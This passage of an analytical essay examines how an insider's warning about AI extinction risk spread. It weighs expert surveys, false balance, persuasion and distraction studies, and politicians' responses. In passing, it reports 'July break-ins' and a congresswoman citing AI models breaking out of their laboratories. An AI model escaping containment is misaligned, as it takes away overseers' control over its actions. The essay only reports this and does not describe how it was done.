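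Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore almost no evidence of whether Coxon was right. The endorsements from Hubinger and Marks are better evidence, because they work on the problem and weren't copying strangers. But their opinions aren't fully independent of Coxon's, because all three had worked at the same company and had probably seen much of the same evidence.

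The cascade theory also doesn't explain, except by luck, why Coxon's post spread widely and Sharma's didn't. Two differences seem at least as important as luck. The July break-ins, which Marks mentioned in his endorsement, happened between the two resignations. Coxon also made a more frightening claim. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but Leike's best-known line was about a company's priorities, while Coxon wrote that everyone could be dead within about four years. Three resignations are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

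### A few alarmed insiders as the field

Coxon's statement that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone was one employee's impression of his colleagues, though it sounds like a survey result. The word "could" includes low probabilities, so a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction believes that AI could kill everyone. Grace's 2023 survey suggests that a great many researchers would agree that it could.

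The deadline is less well supported. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and nobody has surveyed a random sample of staff at the leading companies. Coxon and Hubinger also gave different deadlines, as "the end of the decade" is about four years away and "within the next decade" allows up to ten.

Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with the views of the wider field, noting that it was close to the 10% median on the loss-of-control question in Grace's 2022 survey. But the survey question had no time limit, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. If a researcher spread a 10% risk evenly over a century, only about 1% would fall in the first decade. The comparison uses an opinion about danger to support a claim about timing, which is the reverse of Etzioni's mistake.

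Journalists create false balance when they present two sides as evenly matched although the evidence or the number of experts strongly favours one. With AI risk, a fair balance depends on the exact claim. In Grace's 2023 survey, 47% of the researchers who answered the main extinction question put the risk at 10% or more. A television debate with one guest on each side would represent them quite well if the question was whether the risk is at least 10%. The same debate would greatly exaggerate the support for "yes" if the question was whether AI will probably kill us all. The mean answer was 16.2%, so at most a third of the researchers can have answered 50% or more, and the real share was probably much smaller.

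Readers' impressions also depend on who speaks for each side. The Next Web's headline on the Coxon affair set "AI researchers" against the Pentagon. Someone who read only the headline would think the researchers all agreed and the doubts came from the government, but the article also quoted a sceptical researcher, Gary Marcus.

### What people conclude about expert agreement

If people base their opinions partly on what they believe experts think, it matters whether they understand experts' views accurately. Most research on this is about subjects other than AI, so it offers only an analogy. In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of that agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, while their own beliefs and worry changed much less.

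False balance can distort people's sense of how much experts agree, even when they have the correct numbers. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of economists had divided on various questions. Some participants also read a comment from an economist on each side. Those participants were worse at telling questions on which nearly all the economists agreed from questions on which the panel was split. An article that quotes one alarmed researcher and one calm one might mislead a reader in the same way, even if the reader knows the results of Grace's survey.

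The comparison with climate change doesn't hold because AI researchers don't agree. An accurate message would be that they disagree widely and that about half of them see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. This might reassure people who had read only Coxon and alarm people who had read only Etzioni. No experiment seems to have tested such a message.

The closest test on AI is about persuasion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four random messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. On the two leading themes, messages that described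 a concrete risk did better than appeals to consensus.

The method ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if every message worked. It can't show whether a warning about extinction is better than saying nothing. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often get wrong. The researchers were looking for messages that would mobilise the public, so they didn't measure whether an appeal to consensus gave people a more accurate idea of what experts think.

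### Whether warnings make people more concerned

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement, despite wide press coverage. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. So the most famous expert warning of 2023 doesn't seem to have made many people curious, though people can become worried without searching.

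YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups had access to experts' warnings, so the warnings alone can't explain the difference. People may pay more attention to politicians they already trust, and President Trump has dismissed the danger. But two polls three years apart can't separate the effect of any single warning, such as Coxon's post, from the effects of everything else that happened.

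At a public event at Harvard University in March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the case for concern about AI in a talk of about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

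About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. They chose a range for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, on the assumption that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't move to a different range, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
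|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense because people who have already heard an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again. The fall among self-described experts is based on two people and could easily be due to chance. Familiarity wasn't correlated with estimates before the event, so the differences between the groups arose during it.

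The study is weak evidence about the general public, because its participants chose to spend an evening on a book about extinction. Those who stayed and answered the second survey may have liked the talk more than those who didn't. Some may have felt obliged to give a higher number after listening to Soares, and there was no comparison group. When Field randomly assigned AI experts to short readings, reading the case for concern had no clear effect. An hour-long talk in person may well persuade people more than five minutes of text, but the two audiences were too different for the comparison to show this.

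### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Days after Coxon's post, Lennard argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Critics of extinction warnings have made similar arguments for years. If they are right, a researcher who gives a long answer to a question about loss of control could do harm even if the answer is correct.

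Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. They randomly assigned participants to read nothing or to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

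The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read nothing:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
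|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing 69 hypotheses. Six of the seven differences go in the opposite direction from distraction, though only one of those is clearly more than chance. The exception is the impact rating in the second experiment, which fell by almost half a point, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A larger third experiment didn't reproduce that fall. The title's claim that the headlines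 "do not distract" is a little too strong, but the results don't consistently support the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. In the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Hoes told the university's press office that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones (University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). But the experiments measured opinions immediately after people had read five headlines, and months of coverage could have a different effect. Front-page space is limited, so a story about extinction can displace one about biased hiring software even if readers remain just as worried about bias.

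Many critics are more concerned about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Testing this would require following budgets, hearings and enforcement over several years.

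*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the institutional version of the distraction argument. Some critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draws attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that investment grew because ChatGPT impressed people, and the rapid development that followed made them worry about extinction. It also questions why more investment would stop anyone from dealing with present harms. It accepts that executives who oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves could have that effect, but the distraction would then come from their lobbying and could happen whether or not anyone mentioned extinction.

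### How politicians respond

Politicians reacted to Coxon within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create oversight of advanced models. David Sacks took Coxon's claims as a reason to act against Anthropic, and said the company shouldn't go public until someone had investigated the claims.

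The politicians couldn't have been responding to a measured change in public opinion, because there hadn't been time to measure one. Politico's pollsters didn't start interviewing until 13 September. The poll later gave the politicians' demands some support. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the result on 16 September and also quoted Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

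Expert warnings can also reach governments when the public shows little interest. In 2023, existential risk from AI came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. Hardly anyone was searching for "AI extinction" at the time. Officials read the same statements as everyone else, but they can also ask the signatories to explain them in person. This makes it more important that experts answer well, because a minister who hears one confident researcher may know even less than a newspaper reader about how many others disagree.

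It is much harder to show that the reaction to Coxon changed any policy. Trahan mentioned models breaking out of their laboratories as well as researchers resigning, so the July break-ins might have led her to support new rules even without Coxon's post. Within a week of the post, Amodei and other company heads had also called for a slower pace, so his influence can't be separated from theirs. By early December, Congress hadn't passed the FRONTIER Act or any bill to pause AI development.
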